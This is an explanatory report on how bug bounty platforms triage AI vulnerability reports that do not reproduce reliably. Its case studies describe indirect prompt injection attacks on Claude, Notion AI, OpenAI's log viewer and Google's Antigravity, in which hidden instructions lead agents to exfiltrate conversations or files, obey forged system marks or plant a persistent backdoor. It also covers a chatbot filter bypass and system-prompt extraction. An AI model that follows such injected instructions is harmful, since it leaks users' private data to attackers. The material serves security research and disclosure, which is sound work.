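# How Bug Bounty Platforms Handle AI Findings That Do Not Reproduce Every Time

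## How a bug bounty report is handled, and how AI findings differ

A bug bounty is an organization's standing offer to pay outside security researchers who find flaws in its products and report them privately. Many organizations have the offer run by a bug bounty platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that receives vulnerability reports for them. A program is one organization's offer, with its own rules on what researchers may test and what it pays for. The vendor is the organization whose product a report concerns. Before any payment, a report goes through triage, a first review in which a triager working for the platform or the vendor decides whether the report is valid, new and in scope, and how serious the flaw is.

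Bug bounty platforms wrote their rules with ordinary software in mind, which usually does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A product built on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may respond differently to the same input from one try to the next. A triager who follows the steps in a researcher's report may therefore see nothing wrong, even when the flaw is real.

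### From submission to payment

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI systems find and repair flaws that once earned bounties, describes a simple case. Lunary, a platform for developers of AI products, let one customer delete another customer's project because its code never checked whether the requester had permission. The researcher's report had a title, the location of the faulty code and a list of steps that began with creating two accounts. In a guide to its triage service, HackerOne (2025) asks for somewhat more: the affected product, a proposed severity, a short summary, step-by-step instructions and the harm an attacker could do.

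According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI system is the first to review new reports for customers who buy the triage service, typically within 5 to 15 minutes. It can pass a report to the analysts who validate findings or leave it for a person at intake. When it has enough information and confidence, it can also ask the researcher for more detail or close the report on its own.

The triager next checks whether the report is in scope and whether it is a duplicate. A report is out of scope if the program's written rules exclude it, even if the flaw is real. It is a duplicate if someone else, including the vendor, already found the same flaw. In *HackerOne’s In-Depth Approach to Vulnerability Triage and Validation*, Ockers places both checks before validation, so a triager can close a report without trying the attack.

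To validate a report, the triager follows the researcher's steps and looks for the same result. This is slow even with ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues found that written steps often leave something out, and that the correspondence over a report can last weeks or months. Triagers have little time for this. According to Ockers, HackerOne's team of just over 45 analysts handles 16,000 reports a month, or roughly 350 each. An analyst who cannot reproduce the result marks the report "Needs More Info" and writes to the researcher.

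Once the triager has reproduced the flaw, they write a summary and suggest an award from the program's price list. They also suggest a severity under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard that rates flaws from 0 to 10. The report then goes to the vendor, which can reverse the triager's ruling. At the software company GitLab, engineers review the platform's validation and decide for themselves whether the report is out of scope, a feature, informative or a duplicate, according to the company's *HackerOne Process*. Google runs its own program and sends a report to a panel after a security engineer has accepted it. The panel can still rule that what was reported is intended behavior, meaning that the product works as designed and there is nothing to fix.

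The fix in the Lunary case added one condition to a database command, so that users can delete only their own organization's projects. On HackerOne, the researcher may then retest the product to confirm the fix. Payment can come before the fix, since Bugcrowd programs pay when they accept a report as valid and still unfixed.

### What the closing labels cost a researcher

The label a report is closed with determines the researcher's payment and the effect on their public score. HackerOne's *Report States* defines the labels on that platform. "Informative" is for a report that contains valid information but requires no action, and programs often use it for out-of-scope reports and risks they have accepted. GitLab also uses it when a report describes a feature. "Not Applicable" is for a report without a valid, reproducible issue and without a demonstrated effect on security. "Spam" is for reports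 that describe no legitimate vulnerability, as well as abuse and advertising. The table compares these labels with their counterparts on Bugcrowd. Bugcrowd gives points for good reports and lists no deductions.

| Ruling | HackerOne reputation | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | +7, and a further +10 to +50 for a bounty | 40, 20, 10, 5 or 0 points, by priority |
| Duplicate | Usually +2, 0 or −5, depending on the original report | 10 or 5 points if the flaw is critical or high, otherwise 0 |
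| Informative | 0 | "Informational": no fix, though the submission counts as valid |
| Out of scope | No separate label; often Informative, 0 | Invalid |
| Not reproducible | No separate label; Informative (0) or Not Applicable (−5) | Invalid |
| Not Applicable | −5 | Neither valid nor invalid |
| Spam | −10 | No such label among the listed statuses |

Rejected reports normally earn no money. Under Bugcrowd's *Earning Cash Rewards*, only the first researcher to report a flaw can be paid, and the flaw must be in scope and reproducible by the triager or the program. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* that programs on the platform now pay less, or nothing, for duplicates.

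Everyone on HackerOne starts with a score of 100 points. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a high score brings invitations to private programs, while a falling one limits how many reports a person may send. Some programs also set their own threshold. The Node.js project, which maintains a widely used system for running JavaScript, requires a minimum "Signal", a second HackerOne score that Not Applicable rulings also affect. Since February 2026, new researchers with no Signal cannot submit to the project through HackerOne, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Under Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit*, an account whose accuracy over 90 days falls below 50% may send at most six reports a week to paid programs.

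Platforms use different labels for an attack that the triager cannot repeat. Bugcrowd's *Understanding Substates* labels it "Not Reproducible" and counts the report as invalid. The *Submission Lifecycle* of Intigriti, a European platform, puts it under Not Applicable. On HackerOne the outcome depends on the route. If the triager asks for more information and 30 days pass, the report closes as Informative and the researcher loses no points. If the triager rules that there is no reproducible issue, the researcher loses five points. A report can also pass triage and earn seven points, then lose them if the vendor later closes it under another label. The *Reports Handbook* of Trustline, a smaller Saudi platform, is unusual in naming the in-between case, an issue that is "not consistently reproducible", which it treats as informative.

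### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and agents

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to work on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are commands. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page that the model reads, so the victim may not have typed anything unusual. In *From Guardrails to Proof*, Singh and Bozdemir list consequences including unauthorized tool use, exposure of one user's data to another, and data exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker controls.

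A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. The user is the attacker, and often nobody else's data or account is involved. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, its advice to organizations that run bug bounty programs, therefore classifies disallowed content and evaded safeguards as AI safety issues, separate from AI security. It recommends paying a fixed amount for safety issues at each severity level, because many different inputs can trigger the same issue. For example, it suggests $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood.

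An agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by sending email or fetching web pages. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result returns to the model as text before it chooses again. Any of these results can contain an injection, which can make the agent take a harmful action as well as produce bad text. HackerOne's sample price list treats an attacker's use of an assistant to change another user's password as a critical flaw worth $7,000.

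### How fast these reports are growing

Most figures on the subject come from HackerOne. Its *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), using platform data from July 2024 to June 2025, gives year-on-year increases of 210% in valid AI reports and 540% in valid prompt injection reports. The next edition (HackerOne, 2026) gives a 222% increase in valid AI reports, but over two years, with data up to June 2026. If both editions start from the same year, valid AI reports reached 3.1 times their starting count after one year and 3.22 times after two, so they grew by only about 4% in the second year.

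That 4% is probably not safe to use, because HackerOne seems to have changed what it counts. The 2025 edition reports that the number of programs with AI in scope rose 270% in one year, to 1,121, counting any program that received a valid AI report. Sprague, using the 2026 data, told Help Net Security that the number of programs with AI in scope had doubled in two years. Both figures can be correct only if the definition changed or many programs removed AI from their scope. The names of the flaw categories also differ between the editions.

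HackerOne also has a commercial interest in these numbers. It put the 540% figure in the headline when it launched a paid service for testing AI products against prompt injection in March 2026, although the data had ended almost nine months earlier (HackerOne, 2026). There is no particular reason to doubt that reports rose, but in the 2025 edition the number of programs accepting them grew faster than the number of valid AI reports, so part of the surge may be due to more vendors asking for them. The percentages also cover only valid reports, so they cannot show how often a triager tries an attack, sees nothing and closes the report.

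### An assistant that reads email from strangers

Suppose a mail product has an assistant that reads a user's incoming messages, including those from strangers, and writes a short daily summary. A researcher finds that a message with certain wording makes the assistant send this summary to an outside server, which lets the message's sender learn what other people have written to the victim. This is indirect prompt injection that leads to data exfiltration. Suppose also that the attack works on three of ten tries. Its success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attack's stated effect under fixed conditions, is then 30%. Ordinary triage assumes that the same steps give the same result, that one flaw has one fix, and that a violated rule is easy to recognize. This finding does not fit any of these assumptions well.

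A triager who sends the researcher's message once will probably see a normal summary, since the attack fails seven times in ten. Under Bugcrowd's definition, the flaw is then not valid, because the triager could not reproduce it. The same problem returns after the repair. Zhang and colleagues check a flaw by running the attack on the faulty version, where it must succeed, and on the repaired version, where it must fail. With the email assistant, a failure on the repaired version is weak evidence that the repair worked, because most attempts also failed before it. Ordinary software has some of this trouble too, and the BountyBench team ran its health checks on each system several times and fixed or removed the unstable ones. A triager cannot do this when the unstable behavior is the finding itself. That behavior can stay unstable because models usually pick their words partly at random and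 vendors keep changing the models.

How to fix the email assistant is also unclear. In the Lunary case the root cause, the defect that must be fixed to remove the flaw, was a missing condition, and adding it stopped the attack. The email assistant's vendor could filter messages with the reported wording, retrain the model, block the assistant from contacting outside servers, or ask the user before anything leaves the mailbox. A filter that stops the reported message may miss the next one. Blocking outside contact would stop many differently worded messages, but it may break features that users want. The choice also affects other researchers. HackerOne lets a program close several reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all, so the vendor's fix determines which reports can be closed this way.

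A customer clearly should not delete a stranger's project, even if no specification says so. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that an AI feature may have little more specification than an instruction to be helpful. A researcher who makes it behave badly has therefore not necessarily found a bug. HackerOne advises programs to write the rule down, and its sample rule forbids an assistant to access other users' data or change the current user's account. The email assistant does not break this rule, because it reads its own user's mail, as it should, and changes no settings.

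HackerOne's sample price list also leaves room for argument. It rates disclosing data about the current user as low ($500), disclosing data about another user as medium ($1,500), and a high-impact prompt injection as critical ($7,000). The leaked summary is about the assistant's current user, who is another user from the attacker's point of view, and the attacker obtained it through a prompt injection. A triager could justify any of the three prices, or could decide that the assistant worked as designed when it read the mail and wrote a summary.

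## Reports closed as out of scope or intended behavior

When a triager closes a report on the email assistant as "out of scope" or "intended behavior," the researcher can't tell why from the label alone. The triager may have mistaken a security flaw for a content problem, meaning a complaint about what the model writes. The flaw may be real but excluded under the program's rules, in which case the triager was right to close the report. Or the report may show no harm to anyone except the person who ran the test. Of these, only the misread flaw is plainly the triager's mistake.

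Several researchers have published accounts, with dates, of such closures. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, described his in *Claude Pirate* on his blog, Embrace The Red. PromptArmor, which monitors AI products for security risks, described two of its own in *Notion AI* and *OpenAI API Logs*. Two more accounts concern Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. They are *Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, and a post by Adam Swanda, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025).

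| Report | Label and time to closing | Reason given | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's Files API | Out of scope, one hour (25 October 2025) | A model safety issue | Anthropic declared it in scope by 30 October | Embrace The Red |
| Notion AI | Not Applicable, five days (29 December 2025) | None quoted | Notion repaired it on 7 January 2026, the day of publication | PromptArmor |
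| OpenAI's log viewer | Not Applicable, 17 days (4 December 2025) | None quoted | OpenAI reopened it on 22 January 2026, after publication | PromptArmor |
| Antigravity: lasting backdoor | Won't Fix (Intended Behavior), two days (21 November 2025) | Google already knew of the issue | Google reopened it the same day | Mindgard |
| Antigravity: forged system messages | Intended Behavior, one day (20 November 2025) | A known issue | No change reported | AI Incident Database |

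### Claude's Files API

By October 2025 Anthropic had let Claude send network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. By default the sandbox could reach only a short list of addresses, mostly sites for downloading software packages. Rehberger noticed that the list also included Anthropic's own API, where anyone with an account can store files. He hid instructions in a document, and when a user asked Claude to analyze it, Claude saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded the file to the attacker's account. One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes.

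The reply through HackerOne described Rehberger's attack as a model safety issue, which the policy page listed as out of scope. That exclusion makes sense for jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but here the user was the victim. A triager who looks only at the model may miss the difference, since in both cases the model does something it should have refused to do.

Rehberger distinguishes safety, which protects people from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries. This distinction doesn't settle every case, because a person who jailbreaks a model is also an adversary. It is probably more useful to ask whose data is lost and what would stop the loss. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. This fix requires no change to the model, which is good evidence that the flaw is an ordinary security flaw.

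Anthropic's documentation did warn that Claude could be tricked into sending information to third parties, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did anything unexpected. A triager could have called this a risk that Anthropic had accepted, but the reply gave a different reason. The default setting was also named "Package managers only", so users had little reason to expect that their files could be sent out through it.

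SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that after Rehberger published, Anthropic confirmed to him that data exfiltration flaws like this one are in scope and blamed a problem in its process. Rehberger doesn't say whether a HackerOne triager or an Anthropic employee closed the report, so it is unclear whether the rule was ambiguous or someone misapplied it.

Reproducibility was a harder question than scope. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, which he did not record, but Claude then refused the same instructions for some time until he reworked them. Anthropic's bounty policy gives no reward for a report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the issue. Because triagers check scope before they try an attack, the hour before the report was closed may not have been long enough for anyone to try this one.

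The changed ruling also did not lead to a quick fix. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for everyday work, and two days later PromptArmor showed that the same weakness let an attacker steal a Cowork user's files. PromptArmor wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it. The Decoder repeated this as PromptArmor's allegation in *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

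### Two reports that the vendors had not seen

Notion sells software for shared documents, with an assistant that can edit them. In PromptArmor's test, a user uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks the assistant to update a page that tracks candidates. Hidden instructions in the résumé make the assistant add an image to the page. The image's web address leads to the attacker's server and contains the page's text, including salary expectations and feedback on candidates. Notion asks the user whether to trust the address, but by then it has saved the edit and the browser has requested the image, so the attacker receives the text whatever the user answers.

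HackerOne acknowledged PromptArmor's report on 24 December, the day it arrived, and asked for a different write-up, which PromptArmor sent the same day. Five days later, the report was closed as Not Applicable. When PromptArmor published its findings, Notion contacted PromptArmor and explained that HackerOne's team had handled the report before it reached Notion.

Low Orbit Security's *Radar #17* (2026), a newsletter by a security tester, notes that two weeks over the holidays is a very short time to wait before publishing. It also concludes that the flaw would still exist if PromptArmor had kept quiet. Nobody can know that, since PromptArmor lists no appeal between the closure and the article. Still, Notion had a fix running the same night, so its engineers evidently understood the problem easily.

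The OpenAI case involves the log viewer, a page where developers read past conversations between their applications and OpenAI's models. PromptArmor built a mock version of the tools banks use to check customers' identities. The tool read a customer's documents along with web sources, one of which contained planted instructions. These made the model write a reply with an image address that included the customer's passport and financial details. The application correctly blocked the reply. If a developer then opened the blocked reply in the log viewer to investigate, the viewer would load the image and send the data to the attacker.

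Bugcrowd's triagers considered this report over several days. PromptArmor sent step-by-step instructions three days after its first report, then answered questions on three consecutive days. After the article appeared, OpenAI told PromptArmor that it had not seen the report because Bugcrowd had triaged it. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and began work on a fix.

The triager's decision is easier to defend here than in the Notion case. The attack works only if an attacker plants text where a particular application will read it, the application holds something worth stealing, and a developer later opens that conversation. The developers, not OpenAI, put their customers' data into the logs. PromptArmor concedes that prompt injection reports are hard to classify under the existing categories. Still, a log viewer doesn't need to load images from unknown servers. PromptArmor found the same behavior in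 the preview pages where developers try out new assistants, and there the leak doesn't depend on anyone opening a log.

PromptArmor quotes no reason for either closure, so the triagers may have misread the flaw, failed to reproduce it or doubted that it did any harm. In both cases, the defect to repair is in ordinary software. Notion saved an edit too early, and OpenAI's page loaded images that it should have ignored. Prompt injection was only the means of exploiting these defects. A triager who classifies such a report by the prompt injection instead of the root cause will see a misbehaving model rather than a familiar kind of web flaw.

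This also offers a way to verify attacks that do not work every time. A triager could type a harmless image address into the page by hand and check whether the browser requests it before anyone approves. The result should be the same every time, because no model is involved. The researcher would then only have to show that the model can sometimes be made to write such an address.

### The known issues in Antigravity

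On 18 November 2025, Google launched Antigravity, a code editor with an agent that can write files, run commands and use a browser. These researchers reported directly to Google rather than through an outside platform, but they had similar difficulties with their reports.

Swanda reported his finding the day after the launch. Antigravity marks some instructions as coming from the application, and its developers told the model to follow these strictly and not mention them to the user. Antigravity did not remove these marks from web pages the agent read, so a page could forge one. In Swanda's test, a forged mark made the agent create a file the user had not asked for. The attack succeeded every time with the forged mark and less often with ordinary injected text.

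Google replied that this was intended behavior and linked to a page of known issues, but the linked entry described leaks through images, which is a different effect. Swanda noted the mismatch but said he could understand it if Google wanted to treat all such attacks as one risk. His own results are an argument against doing so. If Antigravity stripped the forged marks from web pages, the attack's success rate would presumably drop to the lower figure, so the failure to strip them is a separate defect that can be fixed even if injection in general remains unsolved.

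Mindgard's finding was more serious. A project folder can carry rules for the agent, and Mindgard wrote rules that made the agent replace a configuration file for the whole application. A command of the attacker's choosing then ran every time Antigravity started, whichever project was open, even after the user uninstalled and reinstalled the program. According to Mindgard, the attack worked under the strictest settings available.

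Google said it closed the report because "we already know about this issue", and added that only first reports qualify. At the time, its page had two entries, one on data leaks and one on commands that the agent runs when the user has allowed automatic execution. In the second entry, Google asked anyone who had switched automatic execution off to file a report. Mindgard had switched it off, so the rules as Google wrote them did not exclude its report.

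Mindgard objected on the day of the closure, and Google reopened the report. Four days later, Mindgard noticed that Google had expanded the entry on data leaks to cover more routes and had not told the company. The new wording still did not describe a backdoor that survives reinstallation. After Mindgard published its findings, Google said that it had passed the bug to the product team, that the flaw did not seem severe enough for a reward, and that its panel would take a closer look.

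Part of Mindgard's argument supports the response it received. The company says this is not prompt injection because the agent follows trusted rules "exactly as designed", which is close to a definition of intended behavior. Google might also have replied that the user must first mark the folder as trusted. Mindgard counters that the agent never loads if the user declines, whereas Visual Studio Code, the editor on which Google based Antigravity, remains usable without that trust. A simpler answer is that a user who trusts one project has not agreed to let it run commands in all the others.

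The label on these rulings contradicts the reason given for them. If the behavior is intended, there is nothing to fix, while "we already know" is a reason to call a report a duplicate. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, Rehberger notes that Google's page also promised fixes. Willison (2025) quotes another researcher, p1njc70r, whose report of leaks through images was also labeled intended behavior. That label could reasonably suggest to readers that Google wanted its product to leak files.

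Google's position would be easy to defend under a more accurate label. Paying each person who finds the same weakness in a new product costs money and teaches the vendor nothing. With a public list, researchers at least know where not to spend their time. Some of these flaws were old, since Google had licensed the code of an earlier editor, Windsurf, and Rehberger had reported several of them to Windsurf in May 2025. But he also says that Google began documenting the issues after researchers had started reporting them. If so, the earliest reporters began testing before Google had published the exclusion.

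A broad list of known issues can also discourage researchers from reporting specific flaws that are easy to fix. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a leak of login credentials through Antigravity's browser and three other leaks that did not need the browser. PromptArmor reported none of them because Google had indicated that it already knew about the risk. The browser leak depended on the default list of permitted sites, which included a public service where anyone can record incoming requests. Google could have fixed that by deleting one line, but its engineers could not have identified that line from a general entry about data leaks.

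Vendors also answer that users have been warned and can protect themselves. Antigravity shows a warning about data leaks when a user first opens it. According to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, OpenAI knows that attackers can inject instructions into agents built with its tool, and recommends protections for the builders to apply. Willison records that when the security firm Zenity reported a leak in Cursor, another AI code editor, Cursor's developer called it a known issue and advised users to review the outside services they connect.

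Such advice is fair when the user can act on it, for example when a developer can choose not to connect a service. It is much less useful in Antigravity, where users can leave several agents running in the background and the recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for approval. In Notion it would have been useless, because the data had left before the user could answer the question.

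Google did accept a later Antigravity report. Pillar Security found that an attacker could run commands even in Secure Mode, a setting meant for cautious users. According to CyberScoop, Pillar reported the flaw to Google on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February and paid a bounty. The ruling was probably easier because the attack broke a specific protection Google had promised. But Mindgard's attack also broke written settings, so a documented limit doesn't guarantee that Google will accept a report.

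### The Eurostar chatbot

*Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes four flaws in the train operator Eurostar's public chatbot, which the testing firm Pen Test Partners published on 22 December 2025. The server checked only the latest message in a conversation, so a user could alter earlier ones to get past the content filter and then make the chatbot reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Replies could contain web code that ran in the chat window. The server also did not properly verify the identifiers of conversations and messages.

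The critic mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, argues that most of these findings are not vulnerabilities, because a vulnerability must cross a security boundary and have a demonstrated effect. Getting past the filter of a help chatbot that has no tools only produces different text. Knowing the system prompt gives an attacker nothing new, and Anthropic and xAI publish theirs. The web code ran only in the tester's own window, and HackerOne lists such findings as ineligible unless they affect other accounts. Nobody showed that the unverified identifiers gave access to anyone else's chat.

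Pen Test Partners had already conceded much of this. Its tester, Ross Donald, wrote that the injection did not expose other users' data, and that he had not tested the full chain by which one user's code might reach another user's chat. Eurostar told City AM, for *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login. On the published evidence, the critic is right that the report shows no harm to anyone but the tester. The critic accepts that the chat window should not run code from the model. Pen Test Partners says Eurostar had fixed the flaws before publication.

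The critic would have accepted proof that one user could read another's chat, but he also notes that testing access across users would have been out of scope. A rule like that protects customers, but it also prevents researchers from gathering the evidence they need for a report to be accepted. Researchers usually solve this by testing between two accounts of their own, which is why the report on Lunary began with two accounts. Two chat sessions that Donald controlled might have settled whether the identifiers mattered, without accessing anyone else's conversation.

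Eurostar lost this report rather than rejecting it as out of scope. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* dates the first report to 11 June 2025 and the researchers' contact with Eurostar's head of security, through LinkedIn, to 7 July. Eurostar had outsourced the handling of reports in the meantime and had no record of the first one. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar treated the researchers badly, though they were acting in good faith, but that is not evidence of how serious the flaws were. Hackread called them critical, while Donald had written that they "weren't desperately serious".

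### When the evidence is the model's own output

In June 2026 an independent researcher posted *Training Data Vomit* (2026) on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The article reports that a very long, repetitive request made Google's Gemini, as built into Google Search, stop answering normally and print web code, machine learning datasets and a personal blog post by someone in the UK who struggled with everyday tasks. The researcher believed that Gemini had memorized this text in training and that it included the names and email addresses of real people. Google closed the report as intended behavior because it showed no clear attack scenario. The article claims that more than ten reports on the same problem ended this way.

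The claim could be true, since language models do memorize some of their training text. But all of the evidence is text that Gemini wrote, and Gemini is designed to write plausible text. Language models routinely invent working web code and detailed personal journals, though the article's main argument is that they cannot. An email address in the output may look real but belong to nobody.

At least three explanations fit the screenshots. Gemini may have made the text up, which would be a malfunction with no victim. It may have repeated public web pages from its training data, which would raise privacy questions if the pages named real people. Or it may have exposed other users' private data, which would be a serious security flaw. The article conflates the last two, describing the output as training data in some places and as the production logs of actual users in others.

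A researcher can tell these apart, but not from the output alone. A long passage that matches an earlier published page word for word would be strong evidence of memorization. To test for leaks between users, a researcher could put a unique phrase into one account and see whether it ever appears in another. The article includes no such match or test. The researcher repeated the breakdown in dozens of separate sessions, so the malfunction was reliable, but this doesn't show where the text came from unless the same long passage came back in different sessions.

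The article also argues that Google quietly fixed the problem, and that no company patches something it intended. But Google might limit enormous requests to save computing costs, or the behavior might have changed when it updated the model. The article is also inconsistent about the timing. In one place, the fix comes almost immediately after the report. In another, the behavior fades gradually and has been gone for just over a month. Most of the screenshots have file names dated 4 June, the day before publication, which the article does not explain. They may be pictures of saved chats. Gemini helped write parts of the text, and the researcher labels the day-by-day chronology at the end as fiction.

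The claim may still be true, but Google had good reason to close the report on the evidence published. "Intended behavior" is again a poor name for the ruling, because nobody intends a search assistant to print a stranger's diary, real or invented. It would have been more accurate to say that the report did not show an effect on security, and this would have told the researcher what was missing.

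The stronger reports have evidence from outside the model. PromptArmor put test data into a Notion page and found that data in the request log of a server it controlled. Rehberger showed the victim's conversation, ran the attack, and then opened the file that had arrived in the attacker's account. Comparing the file with the original conversation matters because a model can upload a file whose contents it made up. The system prompt from Eurostar's chatbot is also model output, but it has some outside support, because the chatbot formatted its replies as web code, as the prompt specified.

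### Who publishes a closed report

Published closures are a self-selected sample. Researchers write about the rulings they think are wrong, and those with a blog and an audience are most likely to do it. Some also have a commercial reason to publish. PromptArmor's articles advertise its monitoring service, and Mindgard credits its own technology with the Antigravity finding. Commercial motives affect which cases reach the public and how dramatic they sound, but they don't make the accounts false, and vendors confirmed the flaws in several of them.

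Accounts of reports that go smoothly focus instead on the flaw and its repair. In two examples from Willison's collection, the makers of Superhuman, an email product, treated a leak of users' messages as urgent and fixed it, and Salesforce fixed a leak of sales contacts from its agent. OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, records that Anthropic patched the main flaw in a chain of attacks on Claude. In July 2026 Willison described a further leak from Claude. Anthropic closed that report without paying the researcher, saying it had already found the flaw itself.

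The sample also misses errors that leave no trace, such as when a researcher accepts a wrong ruling, or reads a list of known issues and never sends the report. Reversals are also hard to interpret, because a vendor under public pressure may fix something that its rules had correctly excluded. These cases show that triagers do close reports of real flaws, sometimes before the vendor has seen them. Estimating how often that happens would require retesting a random sample of closed AI reports, which the platforms and vendors hold.

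## Why an attack that worked once may fail when it is retested

A triager who retests the attack on the email assistant may get an ordinary summary just by chance. It is also possible that the vendor's servers were busier, that the vendor had changed the product, or that the triager's account differed from the researcher's in some relevant way.

### Random sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and usually picks one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. That token becomes part of the text, and the model computes scores for the next one.

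The temperature is a setting that controls how much chance matters in the draw. To get a token's probability, the software divides its score by the temperature, raises the constant e to that power, and divides the result by the total for all tokens. With s for the score and T for the temperature:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer support agent whose next token begins one of four actions. At a temperature of 1, the value for looking up the order is e^2.5, or about 12.18. The four values add up to about 19.13, so the probability of looking up the order is 63.7%.

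| Next action | Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Suppose an attacker wants the agent to deny the request. With the same model and input, the agent does so about once in a thousand tries at a temperature of 0.5 and about once in thirteen at a temperature of 2. A researcher who tested at the higher setting and a triager who tested at the lower one could honestly report opposite results.

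In an agent, one different token can change the next action and possibly every later one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compares repeated runs on the same 20 questions. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, took an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions over five runs at temperature zero and 3.3 at 0.7, but its accuracy was 82% at both settings. An attack may do its harm during these actions. The email assistant could write the same summary whether or not it had contacted the attacker's server, so a triager who reads only the final answer could miss a successful attack.

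Temperature also affects whether a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the decision to refuse changed between random draws for 7.8% of prompts at temperature zero and 19.4% at a temperature of 1. In one experiment in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), the average success rate of a single try changed little as the temperature rose, but fewer prompts had a success rate that was statistically zero, so some attacks that never worked at a low temperature worked occasionally at a higher one. Both studies concern harmful content rather than prompt injection, but the same random draw affects whether a model follows an injected instruction.

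Researchers can address this by reporting the temperature they used so that triagers can copy it. Most published papers on jailbreaks neither fix nor report the temperature, according to *The Great Pretender* (2026). Copying it may also be impossible, because finished chat products usually don't let users set the temperature, and some models ignore or reject the setting. OpenAI's reasoning models did not support it as of June 2026, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a value, but according to its documentation the value has no effect.

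Even a careful tester can record the wrong temperature. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of AI systems as attackers, the test program never sent the temperature setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at its default of 1.0 instead of the intended 0.3. The mistake was found only in a code audit. A report that gives the temperature should ideally include the request itself so that a triager can check the value.

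Random sampling is repeatable in principle, because the software computes its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same numbers. Some vendors let API customers choose a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these vendors may promise only to try to repeat the output, because their servers can change.

### Different output at temperature zero

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and the output should repeat exactly. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI developer Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers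 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers had Feynman born in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and they split further after that.

An attack may fail on a retest because of how computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets zero, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. The order of additions can therefore change a result slightly. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The scores for one user's request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Other users' text does not enter the request, but if two tokens have almost the same score, the tiny difference can change which one ranks first.

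Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The repeatable software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software and 42 seconds on the fastest repeatable version.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a larger slowdown. Their server produced 931 tokens per second for eleven simultaneous requests, but only 415 when one of the eleven needed exact repetition, because all of them had to use the slower calculations. They suggest this may be why developers use repeatable output mostly for debugging and verification, and they propose a faster method that rechecks only the requests that need it. They also confirmed that one small difference spreads through the rest of an answer. Answers generated alone and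 under load typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, almost no tokens matched at the same position.

Caching can also change how a model responds to the same attack. Servers store calculations they have already done for the beginning of a request, which helps agents most because they resend the whole conversation at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect on a server that handled one request at a time at temperature zero, which removed the effect of batches. With the cache off, repeated runs matched in every token. When one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, used cached calculations instead of redoing them, 37.4% of its agent runs took a different course. In a version of the model compressed to four-bit numbers, 82.5% did. A researcher who has just sent the same attack twenty times may therefore be using a fuller cache than a triager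 who tries it once, and neither can see the cache.

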